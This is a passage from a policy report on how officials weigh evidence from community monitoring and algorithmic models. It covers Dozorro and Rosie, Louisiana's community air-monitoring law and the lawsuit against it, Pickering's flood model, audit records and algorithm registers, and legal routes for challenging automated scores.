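The project is still active, but it is unclear whether it still uses the model. Transparency International Ukraine's *In six months DOZORRO helped the state save over UAH 383 million* (2026) credits experts who examined 92 procurements in June 2026, found violations in 60 and sent 57 appeals. Neither that report nor the project's five-year list of milestones mentions AI.

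Two of this year's cases show why a buyer needs a chance to answer. Dozorro's experts told a Ukrainian National Guard supply base that it was probably overpaying by 2.1 million hryvnias to refurbish a sports complex. The base checked the prices itself and cut the contract by almost 2.4 million hryvnias. In Donetsk Region, the experts questioned a water utility that was paying nearly 40% above the market price for crushed stone and sand. The utility replied that it had checked its prices and that the fighting had left few suppliers. That could be true, and a comparison with prices elsewhere would not reveal the shortage.

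The experts took the second case to prosecutors, who opened criminal proceedings. Transparency International Ukraine (2026) then counted UAH 4.2 million from the case among its savings for May, although opening an investigation does not establish that anyone overpaid.

### Rosie and legislators' expenses

Brazil's Rosie also looked for suspicious spending, but in legislators' expense claims, so it offers no direct evidence about tenders. It came from Operação Serenata de Amor, which a group of programmers crowdfunded in 2016. Harvard's *Operation Love Serenade* describes a team of ten with hundreds of volunteers. They had more than 20,000 claims a month from members of Congress to check, according to the World Bank's *Rosie the Robot*.

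Volunteers built Rosie, but they did not train it by rating claims the way the Dozorro experts had rated tenders. Serenata de Amor's *How it works* explains that the software downloads public expense records going back to 2009, combines them with data on companies, and runs the result through classifiers that look for things like an unusually expensive meal or claims from places too far apart to visit in one day. Most of the judgement therefore lay in choosing the tests.

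This approach makes flags easier to explain. A legislator can answer "this lunch cost far more than others at the same restaurant" by producing the bill. A complex model's unexplained score is much harder to answer. In *Unpacking the logic behind the magic in the use of AI*, Sanchez-Graells calls such opacity a major obstacle to using corruption screening in practice.

Rosie has no reliable hit rate either. In early 2017, the volunteers reported to the lower house 629 expense claims by 216 deputies, but that figure does not show how many claims broke the rules. A few deputies paid money back. The house's administrators had limited power to do more, because its rules had them check that the paperwork was in order and left deputies to vouch that an expense was allowed.

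The project therefore relied on publicity. Rosie posted suspicious claims on Twitter and invited the public to question the deputies. This put pressure on politicians whom nobody else was checking, but it also meant accusing them before any inquiry. Doing so is easier to justify with elected politicians spending public money than with a small company bidding for a contract. The code is still public, though the volunteers now work mostly on Querido Diário, a project that makes local government gazettes searchable.

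### Flags, preferences and findings of fact

A flag can be very useful even if it is usually wrong. Suppose 2% of tenders are rigged, and a model's flags are right 20% of the time. An auditor who follows the flags will find ten times as many rigged tenders as one who checks the same number at random. That would help greatly in Ukraine, where Dozorro estimated that the State Audit Service monitored less than 2% of tenders. But four out of five flagged tenders would be clean, so a buyer who cancelled contracts because of a flag alone would mostly harm companies that had done nothing wrong. A flag justifies an inquiry only if its hit rate is known and someone can check the reason for it.

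A preference, such as residents finding one bench more welcoming than another, needs different support because an auditor has no independent fact to check it against. The city has to show who answered, what it asked them, and whether other residents would probably agree. It also needs legal permission to count the preference. It may have that permission when it writes a plan or announces an award criterion, but usually lacks it when it decides on a permit.

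A finding that a company colluded, or that a garage entrance makes a sidewalk too steep, needs evidence about that company or sidewalk, and the people who stand to lose must have had a chance to dispute it.

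## Community measurements and models that officials have accepted or refused

Residents who want officials to act have often had to collect their own evidence. In Louisiana, residents measured air pollution near chemical plants, and the state passed a law restricting how they could use the results. In the English town of Pickering, residents helped to build a computer model of floods, and public bodies then built flood works broadly based on its results. Although neither case involved AI, officials in both had to decide how far to trust evidence they had not produced themselves, as they must with a community-trained model.

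### What Louisiana requires of community air monitoring

The industrial corridor between Baton Rouge and New Orleans has some of the highest cancer rates from toxic air pollution in the United States. Floodlight's *Louisiana communities are left in the dark on toxic air* reported in July 2026 that ten of the state's heaviest air polluters had no public monitor within five miles. The state did not measure ethylene oxide, chloroprene or formaldehyde, the three chemicals that researchers say cause most of the area's cancer risk.

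The state's environment department puts the cost of a regulatory-grade monitoring site at $791,000, plus at least $150,000 a year to run it. Residents' groups have therefore turned to cheaper devices such as the PurpleAir sensor, which measures fine particles and costs a few hundred dollars. The federal EPA has encouraged them by lending sensors and paying for some.

Louisiana's Community Air Monitoring Reliability Act of 2024 sets standards for community groups that monitor the air. *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum in Support of Their Combined Motion for Summary Judgment*, by the groups' lawyers (Bookbinder, Harrod and colleagues, 2025), reproduces the full text. Groups that monitor the air in order to allege a violation must use the methods that the EPA has approved for official monitoring. A separate section, which does not mention allegations, requires the latest EPA methods for equipment and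 analysis in general and rules out proprietary equipment. Groups must also have an accredited laboratory analyse the data or supply a "quality assurance certification", which the Act does not define. PurpleAir sensors do not use an approved method, so a group cannot satisfy the Act with them, however carefully it operates them.

| Use of community data | Data that meet the Act's standards | Data that do not |
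|---|---|---|
| Telling the public | Allowed, with an explanation of context and uncertainties | Disputed in court |
| Checking whether an area meets air-quality standards | The state may use them | Unclear |
| Supporting a fine or legal action | Allowed, but the data alone cannot prove that a plant broke a rule | Barred |

The bar on supporting a fine or legal action applies to "any person" as well as the state. Companies that run industrial plants are exempt from the whole Act when they do their own monitoring.

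The Act contains no penalties of its own, but legislators placed it in a part of the state code that officials can enforce with fines of up to $32,500 a day, plus $1 million for a deliberate violation. Several groups limited what they shared publicly before the state had tried to fine any of them. According to Environmental Integrity Project's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2025), Micah Six Eight Mission stopped posting its results on Facebook and flying coloured flags to show how clean the air was. The Descendants Project dropped its plan to display live readings in a museum. Kimbrelle Kyereh, who lives a few hundred feet from chemical storage tanks, stopped collecting samples in her yard and told Floodlight, "I shut my mouth like they wanted me to."

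### The case for strict standards

The Louisiana Chemical Association, which represents 70 companies, helped draft the Act. Its president told Floodlight that the law requires enforcement data to meet minimum EPA standards and still lets residents monitor the air for their own information. In Kentucky, where legislators passed a similar law, an industry representative made much the same argument to WKMS (2025), a public radio station, citing the size of the penalties that companies face.

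Cheap sensors do make mistakes. Barkjohn, Gantt and Clements (2021), in *Development and Application of a United States-wide Correction for PM2.5 Data Collected with the PurpleAir Sensor*, compared PurpleAir readings with those of official monitors beside them. The sensors tended to read too high, and humidity affected them. The researchers proposed this correction, in micrograms per cubic metre:

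corrected reading = 0.524 × sensor reading − 0.0862 × relative humidity (%) + 5.75

If a sensor shows a daily average of 40 at 70% humidity, the corrected figure is about 21. The federal daily standard is 35, so a group that published the raw number could alarm its neighbours needlessly. The correction reduced the typical error from 8 micrograms to 3. An error of 3 hardly matters to someone deciding whether to close the windows, but it could matter a great deal to a company accused of narrowly exceeding a limit. Even a perfect reading in someone's yard does not establish whether the pollution came from traffic or a plant, or which plant.

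These are good reasons to demand more than a raw sensor reading before fining anyone, but weaker reasons to insist on EPA approval, because an instrument can be accurate without it. Johns Hopkins University researchers measured ethylene oxide and chloroprene for some of the groups with a mobile laboratory that the complaint describes as extremely sensitive and precise. The EPA had not approved its methods, so its data fell short of the Act's standards too. The state's own mobile laboratories also use some unapproved instruments, but the Act does not restrict them.

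### The lawsuit and similar laws elsewhere

Six community groups sued Louisiana officials in federal court in May 2025. They argue that the Act violates their freedom of speech because it restricts them according to who they are and what they say. Under the Act's section on allegations, a group can use any sensor to report clean air but needs an approved method to report a violation. The groups also argue that the Act violates their right to petition the government because they cannot safely send their readings to regulators.

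Their other main claim is that the Act conflicts with the federal Clean Air Act, which lets the EPA enforce pollution limits using "any information available." Federal law also lets private citizens sue polluters after giving the EPA and the state 60 days' notice, but Louisiana's law restricts the data they can put in that notice. Micah Six Eight Mission has a more immediate problem because its EPA grant requires it to report quarterly readings from a device that does not meet Louisiana's standards.

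The state replies that the Act is only a rule of evidence for its own enforcement cases. It compares the Act to the hearsay rule, which generally keeps second-hand statements out of trials. On this reading, the groups can publish whatever they like and have silenced themselves unnecessarily. In *Plaintiffs’ Reply in Support of Their Motion for Summary Judgment*, Bookbinder, Harrod and colleagues (2025) answer that hearsay rules bind both sides, whereas this Act binds only community programmes. They add that the state has not promised not to fine the groups if the court rejects its interpretation.

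The groups have the better argument about the wording. The Act's section on communication covers "any release" of monitoring data and does not mention enforcement, and its stated purpose is to give the public accurate information. A judge could still adopt the state's narrower reading, which would at least let the groups publish again.

The court does not appear to have ruled yet. The two sides were still exchanging arguments in October 2025. *Rise St. James v. Burdette*, a page by Public Citizen, which helps represent the groups, listed no decision in December 2025, and Floodlight's July 2026 investigation did not mention one.

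Kentucky followed with a milder law, *House Bill 137* (2025), which took effect without the governor's signature. It requires enforcement actions to be based on EPA-approved methods or on other defensible, quality-assured data that the EPA accepts. This leaves room for better sensors, and the law does not restrict what residents may publish. But the Kentucky Resources Council, an environmental group, objects that the law stops officials from basing an enforcement action on residents' photographs and videos, whereas the Clean Air Act allows any credible evidence. Ohio has also adopted restrictions, while proposals in West Virginia failed, according to Business Report's *Louisiana restricts the use of community air data as federal monitoring declines*.

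### Pickering's flood model

Pickering, a market town in North Yorkshire, flooded four times between 1999 and 2007. The 2007 flood did about £7 million of damage. The Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, had considered building walls through the town, but they would have protected too few properties to justify the cost under national funding rules.

The hydrologist Stuart Lane, the geographer Sarah Whatmore and colleagues then invited residents to join them in the Ryedale Flood Research Group, named after the surrounding district. They describe the work in *Doing Flood Risk Science Differently* (2011). Residents and scientists met regularly in Pickering for about a year and decided together what to model, whereas scientists usually build a flood model first and then ask residents about the results.

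The residents changed the question to whether the valley upstream could hold water back, so that the town would need less protection. The scientists' existing models were poorly suited to this, so they wrote a new one to test the effect of "bunds", low barriers that let a stream's normal flow through but hold back some of a flood. Residents contributed their observations of how the water had behaved in past floods and questioned the model's assumptions as it developed.

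Upstream storage holds back water until the stream can carry it safely. If a flood brings 10 cubic metres a second more than the channel through the town can take, a 120,000-cubic-metre storage area could absorb the excess for 3 hours and 20 minutes, which may be long enough for the peak to pass.

The group exhibited its findings in the town in 2008. The government was looking for places to test natural flood management, and in 2009 it funded a project called Slowing the Flow at Pickering. Forest Research, a government research agency, led it with the Environment Agency and other partners. Some of the group's modellers helped choose sites, and residents had a place on the project's board. The partners planted trees, built more than 100 dams from logs and branches, and in 2015 completed a storage area that can hold about 120,000 cubic metres of water.

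The group had modelled and proposed a series of small bunds, but engineers replaced this design with one large storage area. A bund that burst could have sent a wave of water into the town, so reservoir-safety rules required much heavier construction.

The first serious test of the completed works came on 26 December 2015, when about 50 millimetres of rain fell in 36 hours. Pickering escaped the flooding that hit much of northern England. The partners estimated that the works had reduced the peak flow by 15–20%, roughly half of it due to the storage area and half to the measures upstream.

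That is encouraging, but less rain fell there than in the worst-hit places, and the partners were assessing their own project and had to model what would have happened without the works. Their larger claim, that the works cut the yearly chance of a flood from 25% to 4% or less, will take decades to check. Even at the old rate, the town had a 24% chance of going five years without a flood.

### Why officials reacted so differently

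Part of the explanation could be calibration, which means checking a measurement or model against something people already trust. In Pickering, an official gauge records the stream's flow, so the modellers could compare their results with real floods. Louisiana's groups often had no official monitor nearby, which was why they wanted sensors. A general correction like the one for PurpleAir helps with fine particles, but not with sensors that give a single total for many different chemical vapours, because residents cannot tell from that total whether they are breathing a carcinogen.

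Expert involvement helped in Pickering too, because Lane and Whatmore's team could defend the model in terms that engineers recognised. But Louisiana's groups also worked with experts, from Johns Hopkins, Colorado State University and Louisiana State University. The state's restrictions covered the university researchers' sophisticated instruments as well as the cheap sensors, so neither poor equipment nor a lack of expertise fully explains why the law excluded their data.

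How much opponents stand to lose seems to matter more. Nobody would be fined if the Pickering model was right, and the Environment Agency had no affordable scheme of its own to defend. In Louisiana, an accurate reading could help convict a company. In 2021, a chemical association employee opposed a bill requiring monitors at plants' boundaries, partly because "false readings" could expose companies to lawsuits.

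The companies also helped write the standard of proof in Louisiana, and it does not apply to them. Federal rules let some plants report estimates of their emissions instead of measurements. When the EPA required temporary monitors at industrial sites, 97% of facilities had underreported their emissions, according to a ProPublica investigation that Floodlight cites. A company's inaccurate estimate can therefore enter the official figures, while a resident's more accurate measurement may not count towards a fine. In Pickering, the residents and scientists chose the questions and assumptions together, but engineers who would be held responsible if a dam burst set the final standard.

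Two cases are too few to show how much each difference mattered. Officials in Pickering might have been less welcoming if the model had indicated that a particular landowner was responsible for the floods.

### Weaker evidence for an inspection, stronger evidence for a fine

A sensible rule would match the strength of the evidence to what officials want to do with it. Suppose readings from three PurpleAir sensors downwind of a storage terminal jump at two in the morning and remain high after correction, while a sensor upwind shows no jump. That should be enough to send an inspector, just as a flagged tender can justify an inquiry, because an unnecessary visit burdens the company little. A fine should require more evidence, since someone might have been burning rubbish nearby, and the company should have a chance to say so. If the inspector then finds a leaking valve and measures the emissions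 with a reliable method, the state has a much stronger case.

People in Pickering followed something like this rule without calling it one. The group's fairly simple model was good enough to show that upstream storage deserved a serious look, but engineers did more work before anyone built it because the model was not adequate for designing a structure that could endanger people if it failed.

Parts of Louisiana's Act also fit the rule, since it lets the state use community data to look for sources of pollution but requires more evidence for a penalty. Even the provision that community data alone cannot prove a violation is defensible in many cases, though it should apply to any data that fail to identify the source, whoever collected them. The Act goes wrong by requiring approved equipment even for analysis that residents only want to share with their neighbours. Kentucky's version comes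 closer to a graded rule, since residents can publish freely and a photograph of black smoke could presumably still prompt an inspection.

One weakness of the rule is that pollution may disappear before an inspector arrives. When flammable naphtha leaked from a Marathon refinery in 2023, the state took more than six hours to begin monitoring the air. A shorter leak could have ended by then, leaving only the residents' readings. One solution is to give residents canisters that they can fill when a sensor reading rises and send to an accredited laboratory. The laboratory could identify the chemicals, and officials could compare the result with wind data and the plant's own records before deciding on a penalty.

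Officials may also ignore good evidence. According to the Environmental Integrity Project, the state responded to hundreds of complaints about smells near New Orleans by installing a temporary monitor, which recorded fine particles above national standards. The state later removed it, and residents began their own monitoring. If officials can fail to act even on an official reading, allowing them to consider community data will not achieve much. A graded rule needs to require officials to act, for example by inspecting within a set number of days or explaining in writing why an inspection is unnecessary.

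### When residents cannot afford the approved method

The most serious objection to strict standards is that they can silence the people most exposed to harm. RISE St. James, one of the groups suing Louisiana, wants to test for ethylene oxide and chloroprene, which the state does not monitor in its parish, but says it would struggle to afford the methods the Act requires. Floodlight's *Environmental groups sue over Louisiana’s ban on community air monitoring* reports that the Louisiana Environmental Action Network received $500,000 in federal money for community monitoring. Even that would not pay for one regulatory-grade site at the state's estimated price. A single approved monitor costs less, but still typically tens of thousands of dollars.

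Wealthier places can more easily hire consultants and are less likely to be next to a refinery. A rule that looks neutral can therefore produce plenty of acceptable evidence about places with little pollution and almost none about heavily polluted ones. If officials then treat the lack of acceptable evidence as a sign of clean air, they will protect the people in greatest danger the least.

Once residents have produced a credible warning, it would be fairer for the public to pay for stronger evidence than to lower the standard for fines, since a company should not pay for a leak that it did not cause. Louisiana could send one of its two monitoring vans, or lend the group an approved instrument. California already trains residents to use air monitors and helps to pay for them. Louisiana's spending on the division that oversees air monitoring, by contrast, fell by nearly 15% between 2020 and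 2026, before adjusting for inflation.

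## Records that let outsiders trace a result

In Pickering, modellers could check their flood model against a river gauge. No instrument measures how welcoming a street is, so anyone who doubts a city's score for this has to examine how the city produced it. They need an audit trail, meaning records that let an outsider trace a result back to its data, criteria, model version and users.

### From a council paper back to the raters

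Suppose a city has a model like Montréal's, and a council paper recommends rebuilding Mill Street because its inclusivity score is only 1.9 out of 4. A resident of Station Road, which scored 2.1 and got no money, wants to know where the 1.9 came from. Working backwards from the paper, she would need these records:

| Step | Records | Question they help to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Council paper | The official who used the score and the weight it had | Would the city have chosen Mill Street without it? |
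| Score | The aggregation rule and the date the council adopted it | Would another reasonable rule have put Station Road first? |
| Model | The exact version, its test results and the photographs it scored | Did the tested version produce this score, and from clear photographs? |
| Training data | Raw ratings, and exclusions with reasons | Did anyone drop inconvenient ratings? |
| Questions | The wording of the criteria and instructions | What did the raters think they were scoring? |
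| Panel | Whom the organisers invited, who agreed and who declined | Whose views are missing? |

The official's name is usually easy to find, but the weight given to the score may not be. If the city ranks streets by a formula, the resident can recalculate the ranking without the score. If Mill Street then falls from first place to fourth, the score was decisive. If the planner "took the score into account" without a formula, nobody can do that calculation. The city could still keep the shortlist from before the planner saw the map, so that others can compare it with the final one and see whether any street moved.

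Probably nobody on the panel rated Mill Street. The model predicted its score from ratings of other streets, so the link between the score and the ratings is indirect. An auditor can still find out how much the score depends on any one rater by retraining the model without each of the twelve raters in turn. If leaving out one person raises Mill Street to 2.3, above Station Road, the council should know before it spends the money. The auditor needs the raw ratings for this, since averages don't show who gave which score. The city should also keep the trained model, because retraining on the same data can give slightly different results.

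LIVS, the Montréal project on computer-generated pictures, shows why projects should record their reasons for excluding data. Mushkani reports that the project collected 42,235 comparisons, counted 37,710 as usable and trained the model on 35,510. The 2,200 usable comparisons left out of training probably had no winner, but outsiders cannot confirm this from the totals. A list of the excluded comparisons, with a reason for each, would let them check.

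For the street ratings, the researchers recorded which of the residents' descriptors went into each criterion, so an older resident who had talked about lighting could find out which criterion included it. Recruitment is harder to document. A full record would show which of the organisations the researchers contacted never replied, and why 16 of the 28 interviewees did not rate any streets. One person may have lacked childcare, while another may have objected to the whole project. Pandey and Saxena argue that official forms tend to leave out such objections.

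### Datasheets, model cards, logs and hashes

Developers have standard formats for some of these records. A datasheet, which Gebru and colleagues proposed in *Datasheets for Datasets* (2021), records details about a dataset, such as who collected it, what they removed and which uses to avoid. A model card, from *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019) by Mitchell and colleagues, describes a trained model's intended uses and test results, ideally with separate results for different groups of people. A datasheet for the Montréal ratings would state that each demographic group had two members. The model card would state that the final accuracy test covered nine places and none of the Mapillary images.

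A datasheet commits developers to specific claims, which an auditor can compare with the raw files. Developers write these documents themselves, so a datasheet doesn't prove that its contents are true.

A usage log records who opened which version of which map and when, and software can keep it automatically. Mushkani proposes logging which maps and pictures fed into which decisions. Suppose the planner recommended Mill Street in an email on 3 March, but the log shows that they first opened the map on 12 March. The score was then probably not the original reason for the choice, even if the council paper presents it as one. A log cannot show whether the planner understood the map, and it misses any screenshot that a colleague passed on.

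A cryptographic hash is a short code calculated from a file. The common SHA-256 method produces a 64-character code for a file of any size. Changing a single rating from 2 to 3 produces a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same code. The council could put the hashes of the ratings file and the model in its minutes when it approves them. If someone sues two years later, an auditor can recalculate the hashes from the city's files, and a match shows that the files have not changed.

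A matching hash does not show that the files were fair or accurate. If the organisers had deleted every wheelchair user's ratings before calculating the hash, the files would still match it. A match also does not show that the planner used those files. The method fails if the city can replace the published hash without anyone noticing, or if it loses the original files, which nobody can rebuild from the hash.

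Hashes can protect logs too. If each entry includes the hash of the previous entry, deleting one from the middle breaks the sequence. But this won't detect a use that an official never logged.

### Montréal's value register and disagreement log

Datasheets and model cards have no obvious place for a dispute about values, such as whether a lively street is welcoming or just noisy. Mushkani proposes adding two documents to record such disputes.

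The value register lists each criterion with its definition and what it is not meant to cover. It marks each one "benchmarkable" if people agree enough to set a common standard, "contested" if they do not, or "out of scope" if photographs cannot show it. The register also includes the aggregation rule, the reasons for any weights, and the cases in which the city must report groups separately. A standing participatory panel, which Mushkani calls a deliberative cell, updates the register, and each version has a number and date. If the version in force when the council voted listed inclusivity as contested, the Station Road resident could cite it against the ranking.

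The disagreement log records what a discussion left unresolved. Each entry gives the date, a general description of who attended, the competing positions, the evidence people cited, and any follow-up work with a named owner and a deadline. An entry about a street with several bars would keep both sides of the argument about noise, which an average of 2.5 would hide. Whoever summarises the positions could make an awkward objection sound milder than it was, so participants should approve the entry before the city files it.

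A city that buys its model can keep these records only if the vendor is required to supply them. Mushkani's template contract clauses require a model card, data documentation, test results, and logs of the model's updates, outputs and later uses. They also give the city independent audit rights.

These clauses are a good start, but they do not specify who may carry out an audit, whether the auditor can see raw ratings or run the model, or how quickly the vendor must cooperate. A stronger clause would require the vendor to give the city's auditor, within 20 working days, the coded ratings and a working copy of the model version used for any council paper. This duty should also outlast the contract, because the city may have changed vendors by the time someone sues. Mushkani leaves open which clauses cities could sustain in practice.

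### What public registers contain

Many governments publish registers of the algorithms they use, and the Station Road resident might reasonably start there. She would probably not get far.

The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is a template that public bodies use to describe a tool, its purpose and its effect on decisions. Published records passed 70 in May 2025 (UK government, *Working in the open*) and reached 125 by April 2026 (*Designing transparency for government AI*). *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (Das and Guha, 2026) found 133 that summer. Central government departments must file records, but the UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* only encourages the wider public sector to do so. An English council could therefore use a street model without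 filing a record.

Pi, Li and Singh (2026) point out in *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* that nobody outside the organisation that files a UK record verifies it, and that there is no formal penalty for failing to file or update one. Their example is a tool that Hampshire and Thames Valley police planned to use to grade the risk of domestic abuse. In their 2022 record, the forces listed 46 risk factors and promised an impact assessment before deployment. By 2025 they had not added the assessment or recorded that the tool was on hold. The researchers knew it was on hold only from other sources.

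The Dutch register is much larger. The Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026) showed 513 affiliated organisations and 1,450 descriptions on 5 June, up from 1,034 descriptions in July 2025. Only 41 of the 1,450 descriptions concerned high-risk AI systems. Amsterdam had published 69 descriptions, but roughly 150 of the country's 342 municipalities had published none.

It is hard to tell how much is missing from either register. In October 2024, the Netherlands Court of Audit found that only 5% of the 433 AI systems reported by central government bodies were in the Dutch register, according to DataGuidance's *Netherlands*. That figure is now old, and not every system had to be registered. Das and Guha compared the registers with a separate European database of public-sector technology and could match only 9 of its 168 Dutch records and 6 of its 135 British ones. The true overlap may be higher,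 because the same system can appear under different names, but it is risky to treat the registers as complete.

Even a complete register would lack most of the records behind Mill Street's score. Das and Guha compared registers and databases covering 72 countries, and only the US inventory had a field for how to appeal. American agencies often left that field blank, and on average they filled in 55% of the information the inventory has room for. Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato (2026) note in *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* that the Dutch standard has no separate field for training data. A standard developed by a network of European cities requires one, but cities adopt it voluntarily. Neither standard has a place to attach a datasheet or a model card.

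A register entry also covers a whole system, while the resident is asking about one use of it. The city could help by citing the register entry and the model version in the council paper. Peljto and colleagues describe a proposal for a German register that would time-stamp and keep every version of an entry, so she could see what the city had disclosed by the day of the vote.

Registers may do more for the officials who fill them in than for outsiders. *Algorithm Registers* (Nieuwenhuizen, 2025) found that Dutch watchdogs and oversight authorities did not consider them useful, but that having to register an algorithm could make public bodies use it more responsibly. Peljto and colleagues explain that registering a system makes officials think about whether it is justified, what its legal basis is and how to manage its risks. The Dutch market regulator told Digital Government, a government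 news site, that the national register had prompted it to update and expand its internal one. These benefits are real, but they rest largely on trust that officials act on what they notice. Peljto and colleagues report that only 5% of the entries Nieuwenhuizen studied included an assessment of effects on fundamental rights.

### Protecting the people who rated

The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Participation* recommends that governments be open about the AI they use in participation and protect people's personal data. These aims conflict when each demographic group has only two raters, as in Montréal. If a city published a group's average for a street, each member could work out the other's rating. Someone who gave the street a 3 and saw an average of 2 would know the other person gave it a 1.

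The simplest protection is to replace names with codes such as P07 and have someone outside the project keep the list that matches codes to names. An auditor can still see that P07 gave every street a 1, or retrain the model without P07's scores. But codes do not make people anonymous. If P07 uses a wheelchair and gave the lowest score to a street she has complained about in public, her neighbours may recognise her. Hashing the names is no better, because anyone with a list of likely participants can hash each name and look for a match.

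The city could instead publish only group totals and suppress any group with fewer than, say, ten members. This would remove all six Montréal groups, including people with impaired mobility, whose low scores a council particularly needs to see.

Suppression can also fail when other totals are public. Suppose the twelve ratings of a street average 2.5, so they add up to 30, and the ten ratings from the published groups add up to 27. The two suppressed ratings must add up to 3, so one person gave a 1 and the other a 2. To prevent this, the city would have to hide a second group or the overall average. It would also have to withhold the model's scores for small groups, because a close prediction of two people's average rating reveals much the same information.

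If only auditors can see the coded ratings, the records can keep more detail. An auditor could recalculate the averages, check the exclusions and report whether leaving out any one rater would have put a different street first. Residents then have to trust the auditor, so the city should not pick someone who helped build the model.

Confidential access can also leave the public with very little information. Pi and colleagues explain that under China's registration system for algorithms, companies give regulators detailed security assessments, while the public gets only basic facts such as an algorithm's name, category and purpose. Outsiders cannot easily tell how thoroughly the regulators check what they receive. A city that withholds ratings should therefore publish the auditor's methods and findings.

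For a panel as small as Montréal's, auditor access is probably best. The city can still publish the criteria, the aggregation rule, the test results and the recruitment numbers, provided it describes small groups carefully. Larger groups would ease the conflict, since thirty wheelchair users would give a more reliable average than two and each would be harder to identify. Organisers should explain all this before anyone rates a street. They should not promise complete secrecy, because a court might order the city to hand over the ratings.

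The city also has to decide how long to keep the data. Mushkani's clauses call for retention terms and a plan for retiring data, but deleting the ratings too early would make the score impossible to check. As a compromise, the city could destroy the key to the codes early and keep the coded ratings until the time for legal challenges has passed. Participants could then no longer withdraw their ratings, because nobody would know which ones are theirs.

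### Why the official followed the score

With all these records, the Station Road resident could establish that a particular version of the model gave Mill Street a 1.9 and that the planner opened the map before recommending the street. The records would not show her why the planner thought the score was a good reason to rebuild it, and accountability in Bovens's sense requires that justification.

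The UK government says its published records show how trained staff still make the final decision whenever civil servants use algorithmic tools to decide more quickly. These records describe how a system is supposed to work, but they don't show how an official interpreted a particular score.

Before the council votes, the planner should write a short signed note stating how much the score mattered, what else they checked, and which disagreements they set aside and why. For example, the note might say, "I visited Mill Street on 5 March and found two missing kerb ramps. Without them I would have recommended Station Road." A note written after someone sues is much less useful, and US courts reviewing federal rules would generally disregard it.

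The note should include facts that someone can check, such as the missing ramps, because a language model could have written it. Outsiders can also check notes against the usage log. If planners followed the map in all 50 of last year's decisions, 50 notes claiming that they weighed each score independently would be harder to believe. Even a sincere and careful note can't justify relying on the 1.9 if the log shows that it came from a version of the model the council had never approved.

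Officials should write down their reasons both when they follow the score and when they depart from it. If only departures need an explanation, following the model becomes the easiest option for a busy planner, and the city will have the fewest reasons on file for the decisions that the model influenced most.

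## How people can challenge a result

Good records help the Station Road resident only if she can show them to someone with the power to change the result. She needs contestability, the practical ability to dispute a model's output or its use and have it corrected. Courts in the United States and Europe have worked out much of what contestability requires, but mostly in cases about scores for individual people, and their rulings do not always apply to a map of streets.

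### What a challenge needs

The resident first has to learn, early enough to object, that a score affected the decision. If the city mentions the score only after it has hired a builder for Mill Street, nobody is likely to stop the work.

She also needs a right to an answer, and a ground for complaint that the city has to consider. A reviewer could check a specific claim like "your photographs of my street predate the new steps" in an afternoon, but would have little to decide if she only said "I disagree with the ranking". To find a specific error, she needs access to the evidence. *Making review rights usable*, Contestability's comment on Colorado's new rules for automated decisions, argues that a right to review requires more than an invitation to appeal, because people must be able to find out what a decision was based on and investigate what may be wrong.

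The person who hears the complaint should not be the planner who recommended Mill Street or anyone who helped build the model. That person must also be able to order a remedy, such as a new score or a fresh vote. A reviewer who agrees that the photographs are out of date but can only send the planner a note does little for the resident.

### Five different complaints

A resident who thinks that "the model got it wrong" could mean several things, and each calls for a different remedy.

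| What she disputes | Example from Station Road | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The data | The photographs predate the new steps | Score the street again from current photographs |
| The criteria | "Inclusivity" hides residents' concerns about lighting | Make safety a separate criterion and collect new ratings |
| The aggregation rule | An average hides very low ratings from wheelchair users | Ask the council to adopt another rule and recalculate every score |
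| The model's error in this case | The photographs are current, but the model misses a broken kerb | Inspect the street and override the score |
| The use of the model at all | Photographs cannot show the harassment that residents report | Decide without the score |

Staff can replace an old photograph themselves, but a change to the aggregation rule should go back to the council because it could move money between streets across the city. If a complaints form covered only factual errors, people could not use it to object to the rule, the criteria or the use of the model.

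Even a small correction can affect other people. If new photographs lower Station Road's score from 2.1 to 1.8, the street overtakes Mill Street, which scored 1.9. Mill Street's residents should have a chance to respond before they lose the money.

### The Houston teachers

Houston's school district used software called EVAAS, from the company SAS, to estimate how much each teacher had improved pupils' test results, and it treated low scores as a reason to dismiss teachers. SAS kept its code secret, and the teachers' expert could not reproduce the scores from the information available. The district also said that to correct one teacher's score, it would have to pay for a new analysis of the whole district, which might change everyone else's score.

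In Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District (2017), a federal judge allowed the teachers' claim of unfair procedure to go to trial. Under earlier rulings, a teacher facing dismissal was entitled to enough detail about the reasons to show any error, the names and testimony of witnesses, and a meaningful hearing before an impartial body with some expertise. The judge thought a teacher could not show an error in a score that nobody outside SAS could verify. He wrote that if secret software is incompatible with a fair procedure, the remedy is to overturn the policy and leave the trade secrets alone.

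The teachers lost their broader argument that the scores were too irrational to use at all, because the Constitution lets governments use fairly imprecise methods. The district settled that October, before trial, and agreed not to dismiss teachers over such scores while they remained unverifiable.

The ruling protects people who already have a property interest. Teachers with contracts had one in their jobs, so the district owed them a fair procedure before taking those jobs away. The Station Road resident has no property interest in money that the city might have spent on her street.

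### SyRI and the challenge to a whole system

In the Netherlands, civil-society organisations and a trade union challenged an entire system, SyRI (System Risk Indication), which combined tax, benefits, housing and other records to flag people who might be committing fraud. Officials had used it mainly in poorer neighbourhoods. The government would not disclose the risk model or its indicators, partly because people might change their behaviour to avoid being flagged.

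In 2020, the District Court of The Hague accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim but held that the SyRI legislation violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. Outsiders could not check how the system worked, and the law did not require officials to tell people they had been flagged. The court considered a flag's effect on private life significant, even though it only made someone a candidate for investigation. The court declared that the legislation had no binding effect, so the ruling also protected people who had never heard of SyRI.

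This is the clearest success for the fifth kind of complaint, which objects to using the model at all. The claimants did not have to find someone SyRI had wrongly accused, which would have been nearly impossible because people did not know they were on the list. But the case depended on the government's use of personal records. A street map made from photographs with the people removed interferes much less with anyone's private life.

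### When a score counts as a decision

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal effects on a person or affect them in a similarly significant way. It allows exceptions, such as when the decision is necessary for a contract or the person has explicitly consented. In both cases, the person can contest the decision, give their side and ask for a human to intervene.

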